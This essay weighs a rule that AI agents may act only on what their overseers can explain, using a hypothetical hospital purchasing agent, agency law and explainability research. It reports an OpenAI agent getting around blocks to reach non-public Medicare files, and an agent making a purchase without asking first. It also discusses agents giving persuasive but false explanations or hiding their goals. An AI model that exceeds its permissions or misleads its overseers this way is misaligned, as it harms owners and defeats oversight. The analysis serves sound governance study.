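# Whether AI agents should act only on what their overseers can explain

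## Delegating to AI agents, and the rule in question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. A system that reads an inbox, writes replies and sends them is an agent, while a program that drafts an email for someone else to send is at most a borderline case. As of 2026, agents buy goods, change files and log in to services, usually with money, files and accounts that belong to someone else. The owner is the person or body whose resources the agent acts on. The overseer is whoever has to judge the agent's actions. This may be the owner, an expert the owner hires, or a person the owner appoints who works with the help of other AI systems.

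One proposal for governing such agents is the explanation rule, under which an agent may take an action only if its overseer can explain that action. This is a modest requirement for a single order of rubber gloves but a large one for everything an agent does in a year, and it would change how much work people could hand over.

### Tools and delegates

When a hospital buys supplies through ordering software, a buyer chooses the item, supplier and quantity, and the software carries out those choices by sending the order. The software may crash or send the order twice, but it will not switch to a cheaper supplier if prices change overnight.

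Now suppose the hospital gives the job to an agent and tells it to keep the wards supplied at a reasonable price. The agent decides what to buy, when, and from whom. The hospital has delegated these decisions as well as the work of carrying them out, and it may not learn what the agent chose until the supplies arrive.

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, trace the difference between tools and agents to flexibility and autonomy. A tool's user can ask only for the functions its designer built in, while people can describe almost any task to an agent in ordinary language. The agent then makes decisions and reacts to changing circumstances, much as an employee would, without a person specifying each step. Their example is running a company, where the humans involved "may know very little about the specific actions" the system takes. They had future, far more general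 systems in mind, and pointed to Siri and Alexa as early steps, but their description already fits a purchasing agent reasonably well.

Tallinn and Ngo propose supervised delegation, a middle course between the tool and the fully autonomous system, which would pursue lasting goals of its own whether or not anyone kept a veto. Under supervised delegation, the AI makes decisions on request but has no goals outside the task. A well-behaved delegate, on their definition, tries to do only what the human intends, within the scope of the task. The human doesn't have to spell out that scope in full, because the delegate should read an instruction in context, as a competent person would. For example, an instruction to keep a hospital's wards supplied covers finding a new source of syringes but not renegotiating the cleaning contract, even if that would save the hospital money. Tallinn and Ngo accept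 this loss of useful initiative in exchange for a clear boundary. They also see why owners might not want to accept it, since a system that never waits for a human decision is faster than a closely supervised rival.

The definition depends on what the agent is trying to do, which nobody can observe directly. Tallinn and Ngo therefore argue that people must keep monitoring and evaluating delegates for as long as they use them. Much of the supervision they describe happens after the AI has acted, when users judge what it did and developers train later systems on those judgements. The explanation rule is stricter because it forbids the agent to act until the overseer understands the action.

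### The hospital and its agent

The hospital is hypothetical. Its agent buys supplies such as gloves, syringes, drugs, bed linen, printer toner and spare parts for the scanners, making 10,000 purchases a year, or about 40 every working day. The agent has a budget, an account with each approved supplier and access to the stock records.

The hospital is the owner, since the agent spends the hospital's money. The overseer is the head of purchasing, who used to run a team of buyers. For drug orders, the hospital pharmacist takes her place. Many other people have a stake in the orders. Patients depend on the supplies, nurses work with them, and suppliers gain or lose contracts. None of these people judge the agent's proposals, although a nurse finds out that the cheap gloves tear.

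It matters which of these parties the agent serves. Tallinn and Ngo stress that an AI system can only be aligned with somebody in particular, and that it can relate to different people in different ways. A developer wants its system to follow the user's instructions within the developer's terms, and a government wants it to do so within the law. The distinction also matters inside the hospital, where an agent that faithfully serves the head of purchasing's wish to finish the year under budget could serve the hospital badly and the patients even worse.

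### One purchase through the gate

A gate is the checkpoint that applies the explanation rule by allowing an action, stopping it or sending it for review. The following example traces one order through a gate.

On Monday morning the hospital has enough medium gloves for nine days, at about 1,200 gloves a day. The usual supplier has just postponed its next delivery until three weeks from now. The agent proposes to buy 60,000 gloves from another approved supplier, at 8% above the usual price, for delivery on Thursday. No money has moved yet, and none should move until the proposal passes the gate, so the supplier accounts must reject any order that has not come through it. Otherwise the agent could place the order anyway, and the hospital would be told about the purchase without being able to stop it.

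An explanation comes with the proposal. It gives the stock level, the daily use and the delayed delivery, and it compares the order with the alternatives: waiting, or borrowing from a hospital across town. The agent may write this account itself, or separate software may assemble it from the records. (Reasons for buying the gloves are one thing and the computation that produced the proposal is another; the rule could ask for either.)

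The head of purchasing now judges the explanation. She has to be able to give it herself and defend it when a colleague asks about the choice of supplier, the timing or the quantity, so it isn't enough for the text to sound sensible. She checks the stock figure and finds the supplier's notice of delay, and both are right. But she needs only about 15,000 gloves to cover the twelve-day gap, and nothing in the explanation accounts for the agent's proposal to buy four times that many.

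She would approve the order if it were for 15,000, and she would stop it if the notice of delay turned out not to exist. As it is, she sends it back and asks about the quantity. The agent could give a reason, for instance that the second supplier sells only by the pallet, and she would then have to decide whether fifty days' worth of gloves is worth the money and the shelf space. Instead it returns with an order for 15,000, and she approves it.

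Last, the gate records the proposal, the explanation, her question, the revised order, her decision and the time she made it. If the gloves tear, the hospital can find out who accepted which reason. Someone can also use the record later to compare this order with the other 9,999.

### What the wording commits anyone to

The rule requires the overseer to understand the order. If the head of purchasing is the overseer and does not understand it, the order fails, even if an engineer at the agent's developer understands it perfectly. The choice of overseer therefore determines much of what the agent may do. A change of dosage form that baffles the head of purchasing may be routine to the pharmacist, so making the pharmacist the overseer would let the same agent do more. Giving the overseer AI systems to help her might also let it do more, provided that she comes to understand the order herself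 and does not merely pass on their verdict.

"Only if" makes explanation a necessary condition, but not a sufficient one. The head of purchasing might understand an order completely and still refuse it, for example because the agent has found a supplier who is cheap because he sells stolen goods. The rule therefore requires the overseer to understand an action and also gives her the chance to refuse it. Budgets, access limits and the law still apply.

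The wording is less clear about how much she has to do. "Can explain" might mean that she works through all 40 orders a day, or that she could work through any one of them if asked. How burdensome the rule is depends heavily on which is meant.

The overseer must also be able to explain the combined effect of the agent's actions, as well as each action alone. Over a year, the agent might move one product after another to the same supplier, with a good reason each time, until the hospital cannot operate without that company. Nobody proposed this, and the head of purchasing could not have seen it in any single order. Finding it takes an aggregate audit, which examines many actions together. Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, a comment on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, also locates the danger in a sequence of actions that no single output could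 have revealed.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI had an experimental agent research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent had difficulty getting the figures and, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), took unauthorised actions that gave it access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. It discovered the episode only in August and did not notify the government until 10 September.

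The task was harmless, and so was the method OpenAI intended. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models should answer such questions from published statistics. The agent went wrong in its choice of means, which is what people hand over when they delegate. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that blocks told the agent no and that it "didn't accept no for an answer". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, concluded in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine the methods agents use, not just whether they complete the task.

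The case only partly supports the explanation rule. An overseer who saw the step coming could easily have explained it as a way around the portal's refusal of the request. She would have stopped it because OpenAI had no permission to be there, and a flat ban on entering other people's systems would have given the same result. So the case is good evidence for checking an agent's means before it acts, but weaker evidence for making explanation the test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI came across the episode in a review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no staff of human overseers could read explanations for that many runs.

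Services Australia was not alone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Governments are now deciding what to require of the companies that build such agents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and bring national AI standards to parliament in 2027. Albanese called the direct consequences of the Medicare episode minor, which seems fair for a portal of aggregate statistics, but he worried that the same behaviour could do more damage elsewhere.

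Two arguments support the explanation rule. The first is that owners have a right to an account of what an agent does with their resources. The second is that an agent has fewer opportunities to carry out a dangerous plan if it can carry out only plans its overseers understand. There are also three objections to the rule. Agents may learn to give explanations that persuade overseers without being true, a series of well-explained steps may add up to a result that nobody can explain, and the rule may block useful actions whose reasons no overseer can yet understand.

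## What it means to be able to explain an action

How well these arguments and objections work depends on what an overseer has to explain. She may need a description of what an action does, a justification of why it serves the owner's goal better than its alternatives, or a process explanation of what computation actually led the agent to it. People call all three "explanations", but an overseer can easily have one and lack the others.

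### Three explanations of one pump

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes to buy a £4,000 cooling pump for the MRI scanner. The head of purchasing reads the order form and can say exactly what the order will do. The money will come out of the equipment budget, the pump will arrive on Friday, and the supplier will maintain it for three years at £1,500 a year. But the scanner already has a working pump, and the form doesn't include a reason for buying another. She can describe the order but has no justification for it, and she doesn't know how the agent arrived at the proposal.

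She might instead get the reason without the form. The scanner's service log shows that the old pump has been losing pressure for six weeks and will probably fail within a month. A failure would close the scanner for three days while the hospital waited for a new pump, and a repair would cost nearly as much as a replacement. That is a good justification for buying now, and she could accept it without learning about the maintenance contract, which costs more than the pump. A justification does need some description, since she can't compare a purchase with its alternatives without knowing roughly what the hospital is buying, but a rough description may leave out the most expensive part.

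An engineer at the agent's developer could have a process explanation and neither of the other two. She reruns the decision with parts of the agent's input removed. The agent still proposes the pump when she removes the service log, but not when she removes an email in which the manufacturer calls replacement urgent. This is a coarse process explanation because it identifies the input that mattered but not the steps between that input and the proposal. She can reach it without reading the supplier's terms or knowing whether the hospital needs a pump.

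The old pump is failing, so the purchase is still sensible. The engineer's finding matters more for the agent's other 9,999 orders, because an agent that buys whatever a supplier calls urgent will eventually buy something useless. The justification is enough for an overseer who only wants to get this order right, but if she wants to stop checking every order, she also needs to know something about the process.

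*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on AI systems that plan around people, calls an explanation sound if it gives the real reason for a decision. The decision should also change if the stated conditions turn out to be false. If a bank's system refuses a loan for lack of collateral, the bank should reverse the refusal once the applicant provides some. The service log fails this test as an explanation of the agent's proposal, because removing the log did not change the proposal. The book separates soundness from user satisfaction, and warns against training systems to give explanations that users like, because users may be happy with a misleading one. Language models can state reasons that played no part in their answers, so even a convincing justification is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

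### Who has to understand, and when

The service log means a great deal to the scanner engineer but little to the head of purchasing. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to her peers. They also note that people debugging an AI system will tolerate explanations in the system's own terms, but a lay observer can't be expected to. The book *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* similarly distinguishes explanations of a learned model, typically for a machine-learning expert, from explanations of an agent's choices, for a wider group that includes its users.

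Expertise in one kind of explanation may not help with another. The person best able to justify the pump knows about scanners, the person best able to trace the computation knows about neural networks, and few hospitals employ anyone who knows both. A rule that requires both explanations therefore needs a team, and it must specify whether the team can explain the order collectively or whether one person must be able to give both explanations.

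An AI assistant could help by translating the log for the head of purchasing: pressure has fallen by a third, and at that level the manual recommends a new pump. She can follow that, but she would not notice if the assistant had left something out. A colleague could test her understanding with a question the assistant's summary didn't cover, such as whether she would still buy the pump if the hospital planned to replace the whole scanner in the spring. If she can work out the answer, she has understood the reason. (Checking that the pump is the right part for the scanner is a separate and often easier job, and she could do it without understanding why the old one is failing.)

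How useful an explanation is also depends on when the overseer gets it. After the order it is too late to stop a mistake, but the overseer can still return the pump, change the agent's instructions or find out who was responsible. A later explanation has the advantage that more of the agent's actions are visible. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019), a survey of research on understandable agents, points out that the opening actions of a plan can look inexplicable and make sense once more actions follow, or the other way round. For example, a second pump looks odd on Monday and sensible on Tuesday, when the agent sends the old one away for repair. An overseer who has to decide on Monday should therefore see the actions planned to follow the first order, as well as the order itself.

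A rule that she must be able to explain an action also has to specify how much of the explanation must come from her. She might have been able to make the case for the pump from the log by herself, or she might be able to defend it only after the agent has laid it out, as she did with the glove order. Or she might agree with each step as she reads it but be unable to reconstruct the argument an hour later. Requiring the first would stop the agent from ever acting on a reason she could not have found herself, so it could save her time but could not give the hospital better decisions than she would make. Requiring only the last would allow orders that nobody at the hospital could defend to a colleague.

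### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had in mind agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no further contact, and report afterwards. Their example is a military robot that completes a mission, summarises it in a debriefing and answers a supervisor's questions.

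They require four abilities. The agent must explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose as it did. It must report what it did at whatever level of detail the listener wants. The finance director might hear that it restocked the gloves, while an auditor gets the order numbers. It must explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and say what it would have done in other circumstances. Finally, it must put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

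To manage this, they argue, an agent has to represent its choices and criteria in a form that supports explanation, store them in memory as it makes its choices, and retrieve the relevant part when someone asks. Without that memory, the agent has to reconstruct its reasons later and may come up with better ones than it had. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that a plausible rationalisation after the fact should not count if nobody can interpret the agent's actual decision procedure. He requires genuine insight into why the agent acted, and says that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice".

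This is a reasonable demand for the agents Langley had in mind. A planning program that searches through alternatives and scores them by explicit criteria can save its search, which then serves as both the justification and the process explanation. Most agents in 2026 run on large language models. A language model can write out alternatives and reasons that justify an action, but that text is not a record of its computation in the way that a planner's search is. By Langley's standard, the purchasing agent has therefore not explained its choice of pump, however good its stated reasons are.

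This may seem too strict. Langley concedes that people's reports of their own decisions are seldom perfect, but says they still help show how the decisions came about. Hospitals have always relied on such reports from human buyers. But a head of purchasing has known her buyers for years and has a fair idea of what tempts them, whereas she knows much less about an agent.

Langley also uses "justified" differently. For him, an agent shows justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its actions in terms of those norms. His example is a driver who speeds through red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital and later explains that saving a life mattered more than traffic law. A justification under the explanation rule is narrower, since it only has to show that an action serves the owner's goal. The case for the pump could do that and still omit the hospital's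 rule requiring three quotes for anything over £3,000. Langley hypothesizes that an agent that can explain itself and follow norms will need nothing further to justify itself by those norms, and he proposes experiments to test this.

Langley and colleagues would judge explanations partly by how people rate their clarity and the trust they inspire. They also suggest a more objective test, whether people can predict what the agent will do in new situations. This test seems better. If the head of purchasing believes the agent ordered the pump because of the service log, she will expect it not to order one for a scanner whose log is clean. When the next "urgent" email leads it to order one anyway, her prediction will be wrong, however clear the explanation was.

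### How much the actions reveal by themselves

Robotics researchers have tried to measure what an observer can work out from an agent's behaviour alone. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished legibility from predictability and found that the two can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the simple case of a robot arm reaching for one of two objects that stand side by side. A straight path is predictable, because anyone who knew the target would expect it, but for most of the way it could lead to either object. A path that swings wide early on is longer but more legible, because it makes the target obvious sooner.

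Researchers who study planning now use three measures, all of which depend on the observer's beliefs about the agent's goals, its abilities and the resources its actions use.

Explicability measures how close a plan is to what the observer expects. It falls as the distance $D(\pi,\pi')$ between the agent's plan $\pi$ and the nearest expected plan $\pi'$ grows. This distance can be the difference in cost between the two plans. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) used an earlier measure, the share of actions that an observer could label with a task. Chakraborti and colleagues objected that someone can label an action without having expected it. For example, the head of purchasing could label the pump order "scanner parts" and still be surprised by it.

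Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true goal $G$ after seeing its first $t$ actions:

$$P(G \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Predictability is the probability that she gives to the remaining actions when she knows the goal and has seen the first $t$:

$$P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T \mid G, a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

This version comes from *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu et al., 2018). When $t=0$, it becomes the older notion of predictability, which is how easily someone who knows the goal can guess the whole plan. The paper illustrates the difference between legibility and predictability with a household robot that picks up a knife. Legible behavior lets you tell that the robot is going to slice vegetables, while predictable behavior lets you tell the order in which it will slice them.

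To compute any of this, one needs a guess about how the observer thinks the agent chooses. Fisac and colleagues assume that she expects cheap plans more than expensive ones, with some noise:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid G) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\text{plan})}}{\sum_{\text{plans}} e^{-\beta c}}$$

Here $c$ is a plan's cost and $\beta$ is how strongly she expects the agent to prefer low-cost plans. At $\beta=0$ she thinks every plan is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches certainty that the agent will choose the lowest-cost plan.

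Now suppose that a colleague has told the agent to stock either a new burns unit or a new flu clinic, and the head of purchasing doesn't know which. She thinks the two equally likely. The burns unit needs gloves and dressings, and the clinic needs gloves and syringes. The agent will place one order today and one tomorrow, and the usual supplier's discount on gloves ends tonight. In fact the agent is stocking the burns unit. She can think of five ways to do that:

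- gloves today and dressings tomorrow, which is cheapest;
- dressings today and gloves tomorrow from the usual supplier, for £100 more;
- dressings today and gloves tomorrow from a second supplier, for £200 more;
- dressings today by a private air courier, then gloves from the usual supplier, for £1,000 more;
- the same courier, then gloves from the second supplier, for £1,100 more.

The plans for the flu clinic are the same, with syringes in place of dressings. Let $\beta$ be such that each extra £100 halves a plan's probability. The five plans then have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/1,024 and 1/2,048, and each plan's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all five.

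If the agent orders gloves today, she learns nothing about the goal, because that order is equally likely for the burns unit and the clinic, so legibility is 50%. Once someone tells her the goal is the burns unit, only one way of finishing is left on her list, so predictability is 100%. If the agent orders dressings today, legibility is 100%, because the clinic has no use for them. Predictability is lower, because the gloves could come from either supplier. The usual supplier has twice the weight of the second, so it is two-thirds likely. The courier order gives the same two figures as the ordinary order for dressings.

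| Today's order (tomorrow's gloves, if any, from the usual supplier) | Cost above the cheapest plan | Legibility | Predictability | Legibility if she allows for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | £0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Dressings | £100 | 100% | 67% | 99.5% |
| Dressings by air courier | £1,000 | 100% | 67% | 29% |

The courier plan is legible, because the head of purchasing can tell from it exactly what the agent is stocking. It is not explicable, because it is £1,000 away from anything she would expect. This result seems odd, because a real head of purchasing who saw the courier's invoice would probably wonder whether the agent had gone wrong.

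Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an office robot that might be delivering coffee or mail. Under the older definition of legibility, an absurdly long detour counts as highly legible as long as it could not end at the mail. They trace this oddity to an assumption in earlier work that the observer never doubts her list of goals. To fix it, they add the hypothesis that the agent is following some model she has not thought of, which assigns every possible behaviour the same small probability.

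The last column of the table applies this to the hospital. Suppose she gives the unknown goal a prior probability of 2%, gives the burns unit and the clinic 49% each, and can imagine 20 different first orders, so that each has a 5% chance under the unknown goal. The courier order then has a joint probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 with the unknown goal. Under her model of the burns unit, a courier order has a chance of only about 1 in 1,200, so its joint probability with the burns unit is about 0.0004. The unknown goal is now the more likely explanation, at 71%. The glove order hardly raises her suspicions, but it leaves her completely unsure which room the agent is stocking, so behaviour can be explicable without showing which of the expected goals is the right one.

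These figures depend on how suspicious she is. With a prior of 0.2% for the unknown goal, the courier order would keep a legibility of about 81%. But there is evidence that real observers lose confidence in this way. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) showed people robot movements that exaggerated their direction to reveal the goal. Moderate exaggeration made the goal clearer, but beyond a certain limit, people found the movement confusing and became less confident about what the robot intended.

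The evidence for predictability is also encouraging, though it comes from an easy case. Fisac and colleagues showed people an on-screen robot that had five or six targets to visit. After it had visited none, one or two of them, people guessed the order of the rest. Across 200 participants, guesses were significantly better when the robot had chosen its first moves to make the remaining order clear, and the success rates predicted by the researchers' model correlated with the actual ones at 0.87. However, the researchers picked the 15 layouts in which their method should in theory help most. Participants had also practised finding the quickest route, so they knew how long the robot's moves took. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that this carries over to tasks in general. Nearly everyone expects a moving robot to take a short path, but expectations about how to do a job vary so much that a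 model learned from a crowd may not fit the person who is watching.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, tested several standard planning problems and found that more legible plans were generally less efficient, though some problems allowed more legibility than others. In the hospital, making the first order legible costs £100. An agent that can write could avoid that expense by marking the glove order "for the burns unit", and the head of purchasing could then check the note against the next day's order.

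An agent can also make a strange plan explicable by saying something that changes what the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanation as telling a person whatever would bring her model of the agent closer to the agent's own. If the agent tells the head of purchasing that the manufacturer has recalled the usual dressings, she rules out every plan that uses them. Flying dressings in today becomes the cheapest plan she knows of, and its distance from her expectations falls from £1,000 to zero, whether or not there was a recall.

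### Readable and still ungovernable

Some people conclude from problems like this that an overseer can read a system and still be unable to govern it. She may follow everything it writes and recognise what it is doing, yet she cannot effectively contest its decisions, correct them or find out who is accountable for them.

The pump example gives this claim some support. Suppose the head of purchasing replies that a technician repaired the old pump last week, so the log is out of date. If the agent had proposed the order because of the log, her objection would end the matter. But it proposed the order because of the email, so it gives another, equally clear reason to buy the same pump. She can refuse the order, but she can't correct the agent by arguing with it, because her arguments don't address the email.

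Planning research shows that the problem is quite general. In their paper on the Bayesian measures, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell whether an agent's behaviour is leading her to a true conclusion or a false one. An agent that can work out how to reveal its goal can use the same calculation to hide it. Even a perfectly explicable plan may deceive her if it confirms a false belief she already holds. Chakraborti and colleagues add that a plan can look explicable when the agent is pursuing a different goal and happens to achieve the expected one on the way. These points follow from the definitions, so they show that readable behaviour can mislead an overseer, but not how often it does.

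"Ungovernable" is too strong a word for the hospital's agent, however. The head of purchasing can refuse the pump, cap the agent's spending or close its supplier accounts, all without a process explanation. She could also govern a stock-forecasting program that nobody can read, if it could only suggest orders under £500 and she could overrule it. Much of an agent's governability depends on its access to money, its records and the people responsible for it, not on anything it writes. People therefore can't measure governability by scoring an agent's answers for clarity, because they would give the same marks to an agent whose orders must pass a check and to an identical one with direct access to the hospital's bank account.

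The claim is right that readability is not enough for control, but an overseer may still have some control over an agent she can't fully explain.

### A strict version of the rule and a weak one

Under the strict version of the explanation rule, an agent may take an action only if, before it acts, the overseer can describe the action, justify it and give a faithful process explanation of it. She may learn these things from the agent or from experts, but she has to be able to give the explanations herself.

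The weak version requires only a justification for the action that the overseer can follow. The agent may write it, and an expert or another AI system may help the overseer understand it. The justification has to exist before the agent acts, but the overseer doesn't have to read every justification, be able to reconstruct one later, or know anything about the computation that produced the action.

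The glove order that the head of purchasing approved falls between the two. She could defend it in her own words before the hospital spent any money, but nobody had traced how the agent came to propose it. The pump order passes the weak version because she can justify it from the service log, even if she never sees the maintenance contract and the log played no part in the agent's proposal. It fails the strict version until somebody tells her about both the contract and the email. She would then know that an advertisement had prompted the order, and she might well approve it anyway, since the old pump is still losing pressure.

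The strict version is very hard to satisfy at present. Engineers can sometimes find out which input an agent's decision depended on, as in the pump example, but they can't routinely give a full account of how a large language model turned its input into a particular order. A rule that required a full account would stop the hospital's agent from buying gloves. Even if the rule accepted a coarse account, somebody would have to rerun decisions about 40 times every working day, and the head of purchasing would have to understand the results.

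## The argument from the owner's right to an account

Even the weak version of the explanation rule would hold up some of the agent's orders, so anyone who proposes it owes the hospital a reason. One reason is that the money, the supplier accounts and the stock records belong to the hospital, and an owner has a right to know what an agent does with its property. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent uses what belongs to someone else.
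2. It may do so only with the owner's authority.
3. That authority covers only what the owner can be taken to have accepted.
4. People cannot accept what nobody can explain to them.

If these claims are true, the owner has not authorised any action that nobody can explain to it, and the agent should not take one. This holds even if the action turns out well, just as a buyer who spends the hospital's money without permission does wrong even when he gets a bargain.

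The rule limits an agent to acting on what its overseer can explain, but the argument is about what the owner can accept. Someone whose agent books her holidays is both owner and overseer. A hospital can accept things only through the people it appoints, so its head of purchasing has to understand orders on its behalf.

How much she has to understand depends on what acceptance requires. If she approves the cooling pump without having seen the maintenance contract, she has accepted the pump, but it would be odd to say that she has also accepted £4,500 of maintenance. So acceptance seems to require a description of what is being accepted, though it doesn't obviously require a justification. She might tell the agent to buy whichever pump the scanner engineer names, and the hospital would have authorised the purchase even if the engineer never gave a reason.

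Justification matters because owners usually give authority for a purpose. The hospital told the agent to keep the wards supplied at a reasonable price, so an order falls within the agent's authority only if it serves that purpose, and somebody has to be able to explain how it does. This extra step seems sound, and with it the argument supports the weak version of the rule. It is harder to justify requiring a process explanation, which the hospital never demanded from its human buyers.

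### Authority in agency law

Lawyers have dealt with similar questions for centuries in agency law, which governs one person (the agent) acting for another (the principal). The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. The legal relationship requires two persons who both consent to it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and advise against applying it to software directly. They warn that if courts regard software as a person, companies will try to deny responsibility for what it does. Air Canada has already argued before a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

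Desai and Riedl use an example to show how the law interprets instructions. At 3 p.m., an employer tells her assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Under the Restatement, he had authority to do this if he could reasonably believe, given her words and the situation, that she wanted him to. Desai and Riedl think he probably could, since she stressed the urgency and didn't limit the price.

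This supports the premise that authority covers only what the owner can be taken to have accepted, because an assistant who could not reasonably believe that his employer consented would have had no authority. But it counts against the premise about explanation, because the employer authorised a choice of courier that nobody had explained to her. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who served as the Restatement's reporter, on why principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose. They may think that the agent is better trained and will judge better when the time comes. If so, authority can cover acts that the principal cannot evaluate.

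Explanation still matters under the test of reasonable belief. If the employer complains about the $150, the assistant can point to the urgency and the missing price limit. Without such reasons, he would struggle to show that his belief was reasonable. The purchasing agent's first glove order had this weakness, because neither its instructions nor its explanation gave any reason to think that the hospital wanted so many. A rule that someone must be able to explain an action on request therefore fits agency law better than a rule that someone must explain every action in advance.

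An agent must also keep the principal informed. Kolt notes that it must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows the principal would want, or that matter to its duties. It must also keep accounts and sometimes ask what an instruction means. These duties give an owner a right to an account, but mostly of facts, and often after the purchase. The hospital could insist on being told about the pump's maintenance contract, but it would have a weaker claim to hear how the agent weighed the alternatives. Kolt adds that the duty to inform is hard to apply to AI agents, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what such an agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

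The duty of loyalty gives an owner better grounds for asking about process. A loyal agent acts for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, though an identical one was available for $300, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The purchase is within budget and the user has no complaint about the phonograph, but he has lost $50 for a reason the order doesn't show. Desai and Riedl argue that developers should train agents to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's specification for its models, a developer's instructions outranked the user's.

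The hospital's pump order raises the same worry, since a manufacturer's email prompted it. Tracing the agent's computation is one remedy, but the agent's developer could also disclose any commissions it takes from suppliers, and the hospital could compare its prices with those other hospitals pay.

Desai and Riedl also propose that AI agents explain themselves before any action the user cannot reverse. In the courier case, the agent would tell the employer that it planned to spend $150 because the document was urgent and she had set no limit. She could then set one. Existing agents do something similar, though not reliably. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 and, he said, did not ask him first.

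This proposal is more modest than the explanation rule. It would make the hospital's agent explain a non-refundable drug order in advance, but not an order for gloves that the hospital could return. It also has a different purpose, since the explanation is meant to let the user correct a misunderstanding, not to give the agent its authority. Desai and Riedl doubt that an explanation should settle who is liable, because an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They also warn that merely receiving an explanation may falsely reassure users.

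### Lazar's publicity requirement

Agency law lets an owner give up most explanations by granting wide discretion. Political philosophers have defended stronger requirements for governments, and Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, extends one of them to AI. He begins by observing that AI systems strengthen existing power relations and create new ones. By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you.

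Lazar argues that good results are not normally enough to justify such power. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, such as applying public rules consistently and allowing people to contest decisions. And they must have the authority to decide, which on his view comes from the people they have power over. Those people can't hold the powerful to these standards without being able to tell whether they meet them. Lazar concludes that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with authority. He calls this the publicity requirement. People must be able to find out who made a decision and how, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

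Lazar thinks publicity is part of authority itself, as well as a way of checking it. He compares authorising someone with consenting to something. Uninformed consent has doubtful force, and people can't easily withdraw consent they don't know they have given. He imagines a town that secretly chooses 1,000 special litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. When one of them tells you to pick up some litter, you can't establish that he has any authority over you, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any.

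Even so, he asks only that governments be able to explain decisions if the community asks, and explaining the system that produces them may be enough. He wants to know which rules and evidence a system used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who was responsible. This doesn't require anyone to trace a neural network, and he thinks such explanations are already technically possible. For example, an Australian government system known as Robodebt sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged their incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

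But a justification alone would not satisfy Lazar, because someone with no right to make a decision may still make a sensible one. If his argument applied to the hospital's agent, the weak version of the rule would require too little, because a good reason for buying the pump doesn't show who authorised the agent to buy it.

Lazar's argument may not apply here. The agent has little power over the hospital, which sets the agent's budget and can switch it off. Lazar also exempts decisions that are entirely the decider's own business. If someone lets an agent choose her socks and doesn't care why it chose them, nobody has lost any freedom or equality.

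The argument applies better to people who do not own the agent but are affected by its orders. A public hospital spends taxpayers' money, so it should be able to explain its purchasing to taxpayers or their representatives. Private companies need not all meet the same standard. Lazar argues that a platform that enforces copyright law on the public's behalf must meet much the same requirements as a government. A company with ordinary market power must still be able to show that it is authorised to act, but the procedural standards may not apply to it. A private hospital choosing a glove supplier seems to belong in this second group.

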